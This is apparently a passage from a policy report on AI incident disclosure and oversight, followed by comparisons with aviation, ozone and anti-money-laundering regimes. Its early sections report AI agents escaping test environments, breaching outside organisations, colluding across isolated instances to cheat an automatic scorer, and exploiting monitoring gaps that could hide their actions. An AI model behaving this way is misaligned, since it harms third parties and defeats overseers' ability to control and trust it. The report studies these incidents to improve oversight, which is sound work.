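Developers had warning of the general risk. In May 2026, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had supplied models and confidential information for the report.

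Five people familiar with OpenAI told reporters for The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* that staff had raised security concerns since before late 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. The warnings mostly concerned outsiders obtaining the company's secrets, so they do not show that anyone foresaw the July attack.

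In August, according to one of the people, an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. If that is right, the company already had the engineers but had been using them for other work. Supporters of penalties could fairly cite this as a case where a threat might have worked, although the embarrassment of July seems to have prompted the change without one.

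### One contractor and four developers

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed hacking incidents in tests overseen by Irregular, an Israeli security company. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error and time pressure in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular had not set up the isolation as intended, so models reached the internet and in some cases broke into real organisations' systems. On this account, the models did not defeat a working safeguard. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by an employee of another security company, distinguishes such configuration errors from the July attack, in which agents exploited flaws.

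*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular informed the four developers in late July. They then told the public separately over about seven weeks, with Google last. It is less clear how long the breaches went undetected. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) dates the earliest of the faulty Anthropic tests to April, which would mean a delay of about three months. Lahav says that the fix was simple and that Irregular made it "during the same day where everything happened", which could mean the day of a breach or the day Irregular found out about it.

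He has an interest in presenting the episode as a simple mistake, and he has disclosed few technical details. But his version does not excuse the developers. Four companies with large security teams handed a dangerous test to a contractor, and the test ran without isolation. Either their contracts made nobody responsible for checking the isolation, or somebody was responsible and did not check. A clearer rule would fix the first problem, but the second might need a penalty.

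Anthropic's case also suggests that developers have a limited ability to find their own breaches. After reporting three, the company disclosed a fourth on 9 September that its own review had missed (KSL, *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*). Anthropic was looking for this kind of event and had strong reason to find every case before someone else did. A regulator that fined companies for each breach they disclosed would discourage them from searching again after a first review.

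Slow disclosure is common. Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security, compiled 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. The list leaves out incidents that nobody disclosed, so the true record is probably worse.

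A developer may have good reasons to delay disclosure, such as warning the victim or fixing the vulnerability first. The four developers heard from the same contractor at about the same time, so differences in detection do not explain why one disclosed weeks before another. Some may have needed longer to investigate. Others may have decided to wait because the legal deadlines depend on how serious an incident is, so no rule clearly required them to disclose.

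### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to help check its findings. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine how the agents had behaved. Goyal and colleagues describe this six-day inquiry, and the investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), give the fullest account of its terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

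They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the data proved incomplete and the company invited them back twice. They took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. Three people could not read that much text in six days, so they used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model made mistakes, some of which they took a while to catch. It had also taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading.

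They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat. Poor test design contributed. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible by the permitted method, and agents given those tasks looked for another way. An outside evaluation specialist could have pointed this out before the test began.

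METR had already said that, for a full investigation, it wanted its researchers to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, they interviewed staff and got most of the relevant records. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too, and how training had produced the behaviour was out of scope.

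The independent investigation did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's internal investigation or its planned repairs. The independent evidence therefore explains the agents' conduct much better than the company's. To understand the missed warnings and the decision to resume testing, outsiders depend mainly on what OpenAI has chosen to publish. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, but it let them state whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions.

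In a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The company received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. This time, the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

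Two researchers found faults in three weeks that OpenAI, with far more staff, had missed, which is strong evidence that frontier developers can benefit from advisers. But OpenAI agreed to the review, set its limits and could have ignored the findings. Neither investigation shows what happens when a developer does not want help.

### Causes and remedies

The table sorts the failures by their most likely cause. Several could go in more than one row.

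| Cause | What failed | Most suitable remedy | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | OpenAI's staff misjudged the June alarm, and many of the test's tasks were impossible | Help: exercises, response plans and outside review of tests | Whether the staff on call lacked the knowledge or the authority to stop the test |
| Tooling | Monitoring gave little attention to research, and Anthropic's first review missed a breach | Help with monitoring and search tools, plus a rule that monitoring must cover research | Whether OpenAI could have extended its monitors sooner |
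| Contractor management | Irregular's isolation was missing, and developers did not catch this in time | Clearer rule: the developer confirms the isolation before each test | What the contracts required |
| Priority | OpenAI resumed hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a service, and Irregular worked under time pressure | Penalty, or a power to halt testing | Whether OpenAI's managers understood the risk when testing resumed |
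| Disclosure | Four developers reported related breaches over seven weeks | Clearer rule with a deadline, and a penalty for missing it | How much of the delay victims' safety required |

Penalties are the obvious remedy in only one row of the table, but this does not show that assistance alone is enough. A company's priorities affect the other rows too, since it decides how much to spend on monitors, training and supervising contractors. The companies also wrote most of the accounts behind the table, and a company would rather admit to a configuration error than to putting speed ahead of safety.

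A rule that banned internet access during tests would be easy to enforce, but it could make the tests worse. Lahav, the UK's AI Security Institute and others argue that giving some models controlled access to realistic online environments may be the best way to measure their hacking skills. If they are right, a regulator has to judge the controls, which takes more skill than checking for an internet connection.

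In *AI Security Priorities*, experts and officials ranked some of the help on the list highly for cost-effectiveness, placing specifications for high-quality red teaming second and plans for incident response third. They ranked sharing information about incidents second for importance. Four developers shared a contractor and found out about its mistake only in late July, which is a reasonable argument for sharing such information faster. Three of the paper's contributors, including Lahav, work for Irregular, and the paper acknowledges that some of its proposals could bring the firm business. Independent reviewers checked the recommendations with this conflict in mind.

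### What developers say they monitor

Published policies can also show what developers lack. Sidhu and colleagues read the safety frameworks of eleven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They recorded whether each policy described a practice explicitly, mentioned it vaguely or left it out.

| Practice | Explicit | Vague | Absent |
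|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for people who find flaws | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Monitoring of the model's outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Incident response | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Red teaming | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Escalation and protection for whistleblowers | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Tracing outputs back to the model | 2 | 0 | 9 |

OpenAI's policy mentioned an incident-response plan but gave no details of how it would work. The July attack exposed the same weakness in practice, which suggests that vague policies are worth a regulator's attention. The evidence is limited because Sidhu and colleagues saw only public documents, and a company may do more than it publishes.

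The survey also covers only monitoring after release, whereas all the incidents above happened during tests, training or internal work. A company that monitors its customers well may still miss problems in its own experiments. OpenAI, for example, found that the automatic review it uses in its products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions, but it had not used that review in the test.

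Sidhu and colleagues propose guidelines for better monitoring. A developer would set a target for how quickly it detects incidents, and arrange something like an external audit if it missed the target. It would also keep logs that nobody could alter unnoticed, and its systems could not suppress the most serious alerts. Such logs and alerts would have been useful in October. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that older high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for this. Before the Hugging Face attack, responders at OpenAI had at least two events to learn from, one on 27 June and one on 5 July.

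Their reporting template addresses the common excuse that an investigation is not finished. A company files a first report with what it knows, receives an incident number, and adds follow-up reports under that number. It marks dates and estimates of harm as known, estimated or unknown. It describes what the system did separately from the possible causes, which include organisational problems and gaps in governance.

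The form does not make clear which dates to enter for the Hugging Face attack. The detection date could be 19 July, when the alarm sounded, or 20 July, when OpenAI understood what it meant. The start date could be 11 July for the break-in, 8 July for the escape, or May for the first forbidden internet access. The form also has no field for when the developer told the victim, which an authority would need to know to judge whether the developer disclosed the attack too slowly.

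### Smaller and open-weight developers

Much of the cost of evaluation does not shrink with the company. The $400,000 of computing that METR and Redwood used in six days would be trivial for OpenAI, but it would take a fifth of the yearly budget of an invented developer with $2 million to spend. (That was an investigation of an exceptionally large incident, so a routine evaluation could cost far less, as HELM did.)

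Responding to incidents has fixed costs too. OpenAI's most serious alerts now page someone at any hour. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, even before allowing for holidays and illness. A company of fifteen people cannot do that, however large the threatened fine. It could share round-the-clock coverage with other small developers or rely on staff who take calls at home.

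There is little evidence on what smaller developers do. Magic and Cohere are the clearest examples in the survey. Magic's policy allows for delaying or pausing development if risks pass a threshold, but is explicit about only one of the eight practices in the table. Cohere's is explicit about three, and mentions an incident response plan without operational details. G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, is explicit about five. Meta, which is far richer than Magic or Cohere, is explicit about none. Writing down a procedure takes few resources, so Meta more likely chose not to do so than lacked the means.

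Developers of open-weight models have a different problem. They publish the model's weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer then cannot see the inputs and outputs, switch the model off or recover the logs after an incident. Most of the monitoring that Sidhu and colleagues describe depends on somebody being able to do these things. For a downloaded model, only the organisation running it can, and that may be a hospital or a land registry with no AI specialists.

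Open-weight developers can still test before release, publish an address for reports, and help others identify their models' outputs. NVIDIA's policy describes watermarks that let people trace outputs to the model that produced them. But the survey includes no Chinese developers, although companies such as DeepSeek publish the weights of leading models, and it does not compare open-weight developers with others. It therefore cannot show whether open-weight developers test less or, if so, whether this is because they lack money or because the law requires little of them.

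The smallest developers need ready-made tests, computing power, a simple reporting form, and someone to call during an incident. A shared contractor could supply most of these at a price they could afford. But its mistakes would affect all of them, as Irregular's did with four much larger customers. Whoever pays for the service should therefore also pay a second party to check that each dangerous test is isolated before it runs.

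## How aviation, ozone and money-laundering regimes help states to regulate

Weak national regulators are a long-standing problem in aviation, ozone protection and the control of money laundering. In each field, an international body identifies governments that fall short. These governments are offered help and can face consequences if they do not improve. These arrangements have run for decades, so their records provide some evidence of whether help has lasting effects.

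### Aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets safety standards for international flights. Since 1999, its auditors have checked whether each country has a working office that inspects airlines, rather than inspecting airlines directly.

An audit team goes through a standard list of questions about the country's aviation law, staff, licensing, inspections and accident investigations. The 2020 list had 790 questions. The team marks each answer satisfactory or not satisfactory, and the country's score is

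*score = 100 × satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions*

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* calls this figure "effective implementation". Every question has the same weight, so an outdated manual can lower the score as much as a missing inspection programme. ICAO calculates a separate score from the questions that matter most for flight safety.

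ICAO's most serious finding is a "significant safety concern". ICAO issues one when a government lets a certificate holder, such as an airline, keep using its certificate without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO sends the technical details to that government so it can correct the fault, and to all other member states so they can take precautions. ICAO can also issue one to a government that ignores a formal request for information.

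ICAO cannot fine a government or ground an aircraft, but its members can keep foreign airlines out. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses every country whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or share flight codes with American partners. It applies ICAO's standards, not its own. A country that falls short gets a Category 2 rating, and its airlines may keep their existing American services but not start new ones. The European Union goes further and can ban a single airline or every airline that a country licenses. It banned all of Indonesia's airlines in 2007 and lifted the last of those bans in 2018.

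In December 2011 ICAO set up a board, under its secretary general, to coordinate monitoring and assistance. According to ICAO's *Policy and Standardization*, the board deals with states that have significant safety concerns, stay out of the audits or fail to carry out their plans for correcting faults. ICAO's *Monitoring and Assistance Review Board*, which covers the board's 2013 meetings, reports that 18 states had come before the board. ICAO prioritizes help for states with significant safety concerns and low scores. There is no large common fund, so governments often pay for advice themselves or look for a donor.

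### Thailand from 2015 to 2025

Thailand went through the whole process, and it took ten years.

| Date | Event | ICAO score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | ICAO's audit produces 572 findings, 33 of them significant safety concerns | 34.20% |
| 18 June 2015 | ICAO puts a red flag beside Thailand's name on its website | |
| 1 October 2015 | Thailand breaks up its aviation department | |
| 1 December 2015 | The FAA lowers Thailand to Category 2 | |
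| April 2016 | British experts start work in Thailand | |
| 6 October 2017 | ICAO removes the red flag after a visit in September | 41.46% |
| May 2019 | ICAO checks further corrections | 65.07% |
| January 2022 | ICAO applies a new list of questions | 61.60% |
| 22 April 2025 | The FAA restores Category 1 | |
| August–September 2025 | ICAO carries out a full audit | 88.03% |

The scores up to 2019 come from *ICAO Effective Implementation Score of Thailand increased to 65.07% after ICVM* (2019), by the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), the regulator that emerged from the break-up. The scores in a later timeline, in Asian Aviation's *CAAT* (2025), differ by less than a percentage point.

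Thai officials blamed growth, saying the aviation industry had expanded faster than its regulators could keep up, according to Macau Daily Times' *Thai aviation authorities acknowledge US safety downgrade* (2015). That explanation points to a lack of capacity, but the government also failed to act on a warning in time. The Nation's *ICAO's lifting of red flag a significant turning point for Thailand* (2017) reports that ICAO issued the red flag only after the regulator had missed a deadline to fix the significant concerns.

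The old department had regulated aviation, run airports and investigated accidents, so it supervised some of its own work. The government transferred the airports and the investigations to other bodies and made CAAT an autonomous agency. CAAT then rewrote regulations, recruited and trained technical staff, and required every Thai airline with international flights to requalify for its certificate.

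Foreigners were heavily involved in this last task. Specialists from CAA International, the British regulator's technical cooperation arm, worked in Thailand on recertifying 20 airlines and helped CAAT prepare for ICAO's visit. In CAA International's own announcement, which appears in AviationPros' *ICAO lifts Thailand Significant Safety Concern*, the Thai director general said that the system the specialists suggested had "paved the ways" for resolving the concern. CAAT's *Thailand red flag lifted* (2017) also credits experts from France, Japan and the European Union.

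When ICAO removed Thailand's flag, 11 airlines had new certificates and others were still going through the process. ICAO lifted this penalty, its most visible, while 463 of the 572 findings remained open, because the flag concerned only the most dangerous faults. Thailand's score still rose by more than 23 points in the next year and seven months, which suggests that governments don't improve only under threat.

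Thailand still had the American rating to worry about, however, which makes the lesson less clear. Thai Airways had ended its last American route in late October 2015, a few weeks before the downgrade, as ch-aviation's *US FAA downgrades Thailand to Category 2* (2015) notes. The downgrade therefore ended none of the airline's flights, but it did prevent the airline from returning to the United States. The government hoped to regain Category 1 by 2018, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025), but a new American assessment began only in November 2024. It produced 36 findings, all of which Thailand had resolved by 12 March 2025, as CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025) reports.

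Part of the 26-point rise to 88.03 per cent in the 2025 audit may reflect better presentation of work that CAAT was already doing. In a paper for a regional conference, Thailand (2026) describes how CAAT prepared with mock interviews, a folder of translated evidence for every question, and a command centre to find documents for the auditors. The score also depends on which questions ICAO asks, since Thailand lost more than four points in 2022 when ICAO changed them.

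Thailand had also recovered once before. The FAA put it in Category 2 in 1996, restored it to Category 1 in 1997, and confirmed that rating in 2001 and 2008 (FAA, 2015). By 2015 the regulator again failed to meet the standard. Passing three assessments had not ensured that Thailand would keep hiring inspectors as fast as its airlines bought aircraft.

The order of events suggests that pressure led the government to break up the department. It did so after the red flag but six months before the British team arrived, so foreign advice on the ground cannot explain the decision. The help seems to have mattered more for recertifying the airlines, which took skills that the old regulator had lacked and that restrictions on routes could not have supplied. Thailand was also under military rule, which may have made it easier to reorganise a ministry in four months than it would be under a divided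 parliament.

### Whether audited states keep improving

ICAO found that the average score across the 159 states with suitable data rose from 62.47 per cent in 2014 to 68.67 per cent in 2024. States improved more at setting up regulatory systems than at running them. ICAO divides its questions into eight groups. Five concern laws, regulations, organisation, staff qualifications and guidance, and their average score rose by 9.6 points. The scores for the other three, licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety problems, rose by 4.6, 4.5 and 2.0 points.

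West and Central Africa is the extreme case. Its score for qualified staff rose from 34.5 to 61.0 per cent, while its score for resolving safety problems rose only from 28.5 to 35.7 per cent. Trained inspectors can find a fault, but correcting it may require grounding an airline against a minister's wishes.

Progress can also reverse. When ICAO compared successive audits of the same state, the score had risen in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fallen in 39 (44 per cent), by an average of 15.3. ICAO takes the overall gain as a sign that its programme works. The falls also suggest that many regulators cannot maintain what they have built, although changes in the audit questions may account for some of them.

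It is also unclear how much the audits made flying safer. Fatal accidents have fallen since 1999 while traffic has grown, but aircraft and their equipment improved over the same years. ICAO itself names the audits as only one of several causes.

The auditors also lack capacity. ICAO (2025) told its members that the audit programmes increasingly depend on voluntary contributions and on experts lent by governments. When its team returned to Thailand in 2019, it could not check accident investigation because no specialist auditor was available. States also ask to postpone audits, sometimes very late. ICAO's revised manual lets it respond in steps, first by demanding information and eventually by issuing a significant safety concern. At the end of 2024, nine significant safety concerns, one dating from 2018, remained open in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia,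 Russia and Zimbabwe.

### The ozone agreement's fund and committee

Unlike the aviation regime, the Montreal Protocol has a dedicated fund. Since 1991 rich countries have paid into its Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost to developing countries of giving up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. For example, a refrigerator factory can get money to replace machines that use chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), but not to double its output. The fund has paid out billions of dollars. Seven developed and seven developing countries govern it, and a contested decision needs a majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can decide alone how the money is spent.

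The fund also pays for small ozone offices inside the governments of more than 140 countries. Their staff collect data, run import licensing and train customs officers. This is the closest any of the three regimes comes to providing what the small AI regulator needs, because the fund pays for ordinary staff posts year after year instead of sending a visiting expert.

Governments supply the data on which the treaty's diagnosis depends. Each reports how much of the controlled chemicals it produces, imports and exports. If the figures are missing or too high, the case goes to an Implementation Committee of ten countries, two from each region of the world. The treaty's secretariat or another member can refer a country, and a country can also refer itself when it has tried to comply and failed. The committee asks for an explanation and a plan, then makes a recommendation to the full meeting of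 members. In 1992 the members agreed on the measures they could take:

1. assistance, including help with data, technology, training and finance;
2. a formal caution;
3. suspension of specific rights and privileges under the treaty, such as those concerning trade and funding.

Suspension is a serious threat because the treaty bars members from trading the controlled chemicals with outsiders. A suspended country could lose its suppliers and customers as well as its grants.

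The ozone regime faced its hardest test after the Soviet Union collapsed. Developed countries had to stop producing and consuming CFCs by the start of 1996. In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine said they expected to have trouble meeting their obligations. Russia was a large producer, its economy was in crisis, and it did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund because the treaty did not class it as a developing country.

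The members supported international aid for Russia, but tied it to better data and a detailed plan, and limited where Russia could export the chemicals. Russia objected, and the other members adopted the decision anyway. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, made its grants depend on Russia's dealings with the committee. The World Bank organised further payments from donors to close the factories. Russia ended CFC production in 2000, about five years late.

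In 1998 the members used standard wording for several other countries in the region, including Azerbaijan, Latvia, Lithuania and Uzbekistan. They would treat a country as a member in good standing, and it could receive assistance, as long as it met the yearly targets in its own plan. In the same decision, they warned the country that they might cut off its supply of CFCs if it missed those targets.

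Tallberg credits threats with ending cases like Russia's. Supporters of assistance can reply that Russia asked for help before anyone restricted its trade, and that the factories closed when donors paid to close them. Both accounts are accurate, because the strongest penalty was the possible loss of assistance.

Developing countries stopped nearly all production and use of CFCs by 2010, and the world has now phased out about 98 per cent of the chemicals that the treaty originally covered. Downs and colleagues' objection that the early cuts came before governments ratified the treaty is weaker here, because most of the developing countries' cuts came later and with the fund's support. But substitutes had become available by then, and the companies that sold them stood to gain from the phase-out, so the fund was supporting a shift that had already begun in the market.

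The ozone treaty has the further advantage that air measurements can reveal violations missing from official reports. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions of the banned chemical had been rising since about 2012, although governments had reported almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. Regulators could not detect a skipped AI safety test this way, because it leaves no trace in the air.

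### Money laundering and the public list

The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It has about 40 members, most of them governments, and publishes 40 recommendations on how countries should prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. More than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow these recommendations, most through regional bodies that work the same way.

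Teams of officials from other governments, with legal, financial and police experience, carry out the evaluations. They read the country's laws, visit it for about two weeks and publish a report. Since 2013 they have given two sets of ratings, one for whether the required laws and institutions exist and one for whether they work, judged by results such as prosecutions and confiscated money.

A country with poor ratings normally has a year to improve. If it has not done enough by then, the FATF agrees an action plan with its government and adds it to a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list. To get off the list, the country has to complete the plan and show a visiting team that the reforms are in use. The FATF also keeps a separate blacklist of the few countries against which it asks its members to take protective measures.

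Banks punish countries on the FATF's grey list even though the FATF does not ask anyone to, because business with such a country costs more to check and could get them into trouble with their own regulators. They may ask for more documents, delay payments or close the accounts of that country's banks. This is the clearest real example of the public listing described earlier.

The FATF gives little direct assistance. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank help governments draft laws, assess their risks and train supervisors, often with donors' money. They also carry out some evaluations using the FATF's method, so the same institution may evaluate one country and assist another. The recipient government pays most of the permanent costs, such as salaries for investigators, and the country's banks pay for the new checks on their customers.

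Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) tested whether countries on the lists that the FATF has published since 2010 were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing in the form that the FATF requires. Listed countries did so faster than unlisted ones. Morse argues that banks and investors treat the list as information about risk, so governments that depend on foreign capital have the strongest reason to get off it. Thailand fits the pattern. The FATF listed it in 2010 and moved it to a more serious category in 2012. Thailand passed a law on terrorist financing in early 2013 and left the list that June.

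*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), estimates that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, or $3.8 billion for an economy of $50 billion. It draws on data from 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, and uses machine learning to choose which other influences on investment to control for. No statistical method can fully rule out that investors were already leaving for reasons that also helped to get the country listed, such as a corruption scandal.

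Morse measured changes in the law, and critics say that reform often stops there. The FATF's 2022 review of its standards partly supports them. It found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still had serious trouble using them effectively. An experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2014) is more damaging to the regime. Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies, asking for a company whose owner nobody could trace. Firms in well-known tax havens asked for proof of identity more often than firms in rich countries, including the United States. Small states had changed what their firms did as well as their laws, while some of the governments that designed the standard had not enforced it at home.

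Sharman had already criticized the cost in *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008), which argues that many developing countries adopted expensive rules against money laundering because they feared blacklisting and wanted to look respectable, with little evidence that the rules would reduce crime. A country with few banks and a small police force may need its best accountants more for other work. In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria in partial response to such concerns. It now concentrates on its own members, high-income countries and places with larger financial sectors. It normally leaves the least developed countries out of the listing process, and gives any it does review two years to improve instead of one.

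### The three regimes compared

| | Aviation | Ozone | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the deficiency | ICAO's auditors; the US and the EU also make their own assessments | A committee of ten members, working mainly from governments' own data | Officials from other governments, or the IMF and World Bank |
| Who pays for help | Recipient governments, donors and voluntary contributions | Rich countries, through a permanent fund | Donors, the IMF and World Bank; recipients pay most running costs |
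| What happens if nothing improves | ICAO publishes the concern, and large markets restrict the country's airlines | A caution, then possible loss of funding and trading rights | The FATF lists the country, and banks and investors become wary |
| Results | Average score up about six points in ten years, with many reversals | About 98 per cent of the original chemicals phased out | Faster changes in the law, weaker results in practice |

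The last row doesn't show that a large fund is enough on its own, because the ozone regime had the easiest job in some respects. Its members needed to replace a known set of chemicals, and a factory that has new machines has little reason to go back. Regulating AI is a continuing job, as regulating aviation is. An aviation regulator has to inspect airlines every year for as long as they fly, and it can lose its best inspectors to the airlines at any time.

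Separating the effects of help from those of pressure is harder still, because the regimes deliver them together. ICAO gives priority for assistance to states with significant safety concerns, so the same finding brings both pressure and help. The ozone regime's members put assistance and a caution into the same decision. The IMF's advisers treat a country as more urgent once it is on the FATF's list. A researcher who finds that flagged or listed states improved faster has therefore measured the combined effect of help and pressure. Such states also start from a low level, so they have the most room to improve, and some would have recovered anyway.

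A better comparison would need similar states that received only a warning and others that received only help. Audit schedules might supply some of the latter, since a state whose audit ICAO happens to postpone can receive training for a year or two before anybody can flag it. Researchers would still have to account for states that postponed their audits because they expected to do badly.

Zaelke and Higdon, in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law, Good Governance*, recommend matching the response to the cause of the failure. The Thai case suggests that this advice is hard to follow. In June 2015 an outsider could see that the regulator was too small for its job and had missed its deadline, and both remained true for some time. The three regimes don't need to be certain of the cause at the start. They ask for a plan with dates, help with the plan, and treat missed dates as evidence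 about the government's intentions.

### What an AI regime could borrow

Auditing the regulator is the easiest part to copy. Outside reviewers could check whether a country's AI authority has someone on duty, can order a company to preserve its records, and has ever carried out a test. Most of this would not require understanding the newest models. ICAO's results suggest giving more weight to what the authority has done than to its paperwork, for instance by asking for the file on the last incident instead of the incident plan. They also suggest repeating the review after a few years, since many scores fell.

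Paying for permanent posts would also suit AI. A grant for three or four officials, modeled on the ozone offices, would cost little compared with frontier AI development and would give visiting experts someone to train. Donors could release each year's money only after checking that the posts are filled and the officials are doing the work.

The penalties are much harder to transfer to AI. A state with a weak aviation regulator sends unsafe aircraft abroad, so barring its airlines protects other countries and puts pressure on the government that can fix the problem. In the land-register case, the weak regulator mainly endangers the country's own citizens. Listing that country publicly would hurt the victim and alert attackers to the lack of oversight. A warning like ICAO's would make more sense against a country that hosts an AI developer and supervises it badly.

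The pressure in these regimes has usually come from large markets and fallen on smaller economies that needed access to them. The United States could keep Thai airlines from opening new routes with almost no harm to itself. Few countries are home to frontier AI developers, and the most important are the United States and China. A small country that shut out an American model might lose software that its hospitals and banks use every day. The European Union is large enough to impose conditions, and a group of smaller countries might be if they acted together, but both would find it harder than the FAA did. Publishing a finding against a powerful state also does not guarantee a quick correction, as Russia's open safety concern at ICAO shows.

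The other large difference is who holds the expertise. Thailand could turn to Britain, France, Japan and the European Union because many governments know how to certify an airline. In AI, the companies that need regulating hold much of the equivalent knowledge. An expert on loan to a small regulator may come from one of these companies or need its permission to run the tests. The ozone fund faced a milder version of this problem. Chemical companies also knew most about their products, but they could profit from the transition by selling substitutes. A frontier developer has no comparable reason to help a regulator delay its next model.

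An AI fund could reduce this dependence by paying for a pool of evaluators who don't work for any developer and are available to several countries. Developers could contribute through a compulsory levy but have no say in how the fund spends it. The evaluators would still need access to the models.

Microsoft has an obvious interest in how governments regulate AI, but its *Global Governance* (2024) sensibly suggests asking which functions of older institutions are useful instead of which institution to copy. A scheme for AI could take audits of regulators from aviation, permanent funding from the ozone treaty, and a separate rating for whether rules work in practice from the FATF. It could also avoid grey-listing countries that have no AI developers to supervise.

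## How states are helped to prepare for disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents and cyberattacks

The international programmes that prepare countries for disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents and cyberattacks mostly cannot penalise a government for neglecting its duties, as the aviation, ozone and money-laundering regimes can. They train staff, lend experts, run exercises and keep lists of people to call. They are a cleaner test of the assistance-first view, because a country that improves under them probably isn't doing so to avoid a sanction.

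### Health rules without penalties

The International Health Regulations are binding rules on the international spread of disease. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote them after SARS, a new respiratory disease, crossed borders in 2003. The 2005 version requires every state to build "core capacities" to detect a dangerous outbreak, assess it, report it to the WHO and respond, and it gave states until June 2012 to do so.

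At the deadline, 42 of 193 states said they were ready, and the WHO gave 118 others two more years. According to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, a government that wanted a second extension had to apply in writing four months ahead and explain its exceptional circumstances. About 80 governments applied, and about 50 did not tell the WHO their plans. *Failure of core capacities under the WHO International Health Regulations*, a legal analysis from the time of COVID-19, estimates that roughly two-thirds of states had still not carried out the relevant measures.

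That is weak evidence against assistance, because states received little of it. The regulations call for states to help one another only "to the extent possible", and in 2012 and 2013 officials from dozens of countries complained that they lacked specific technical help. The record is better evidence that a deadline achieves little without money or consequences for missing it.

Nigeria's response to Ebola shows how sustained help with one disease can prepare a state for another. In July 2014 a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos, a city of many millions. Nigeria already had an emergency centre for polio, which foreign donors had supported, and its managers moved to run the Ebola response. They had been using the same skills against polio for years. Their teams traced nearly 900 contacts, and the outbreak ended after 20 cases, though one success is weak evidence that such help works in general.

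### Self-reports and outside visits

States report their capacities to the WHO every year, and for a long time nobody checked the answers. In 2016, after the West African Ebola epidemic, the WHO added the Joint External Evaluation (JEE). A government volunteers, assesses itself, and then reviews the evidence with a visiting team of experts. The WHO publishes the resulting report. *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* describes how officials from several ministries in Sierra Leone also repeat the exercise internally each year, in two- or three-day workshops supported by the WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control.

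Some governments complete both assessments in the same year, which makes it possible to measure how much they overrate themselves. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared 108 such pairs from 93 states between 2016 and 2023. Both assessments grade each capacity from 1 to 5, which the paper converts to a 100-point scale, so one grade is worth 20 points. Self-assessments were 13 points higher on average. The gap shrank from a full grade in 2016–17 to 6 points in 2022–23. The early gaps were largest for some of the capacities that matter most in a crisis, including early-warning surveillance and emergency response.

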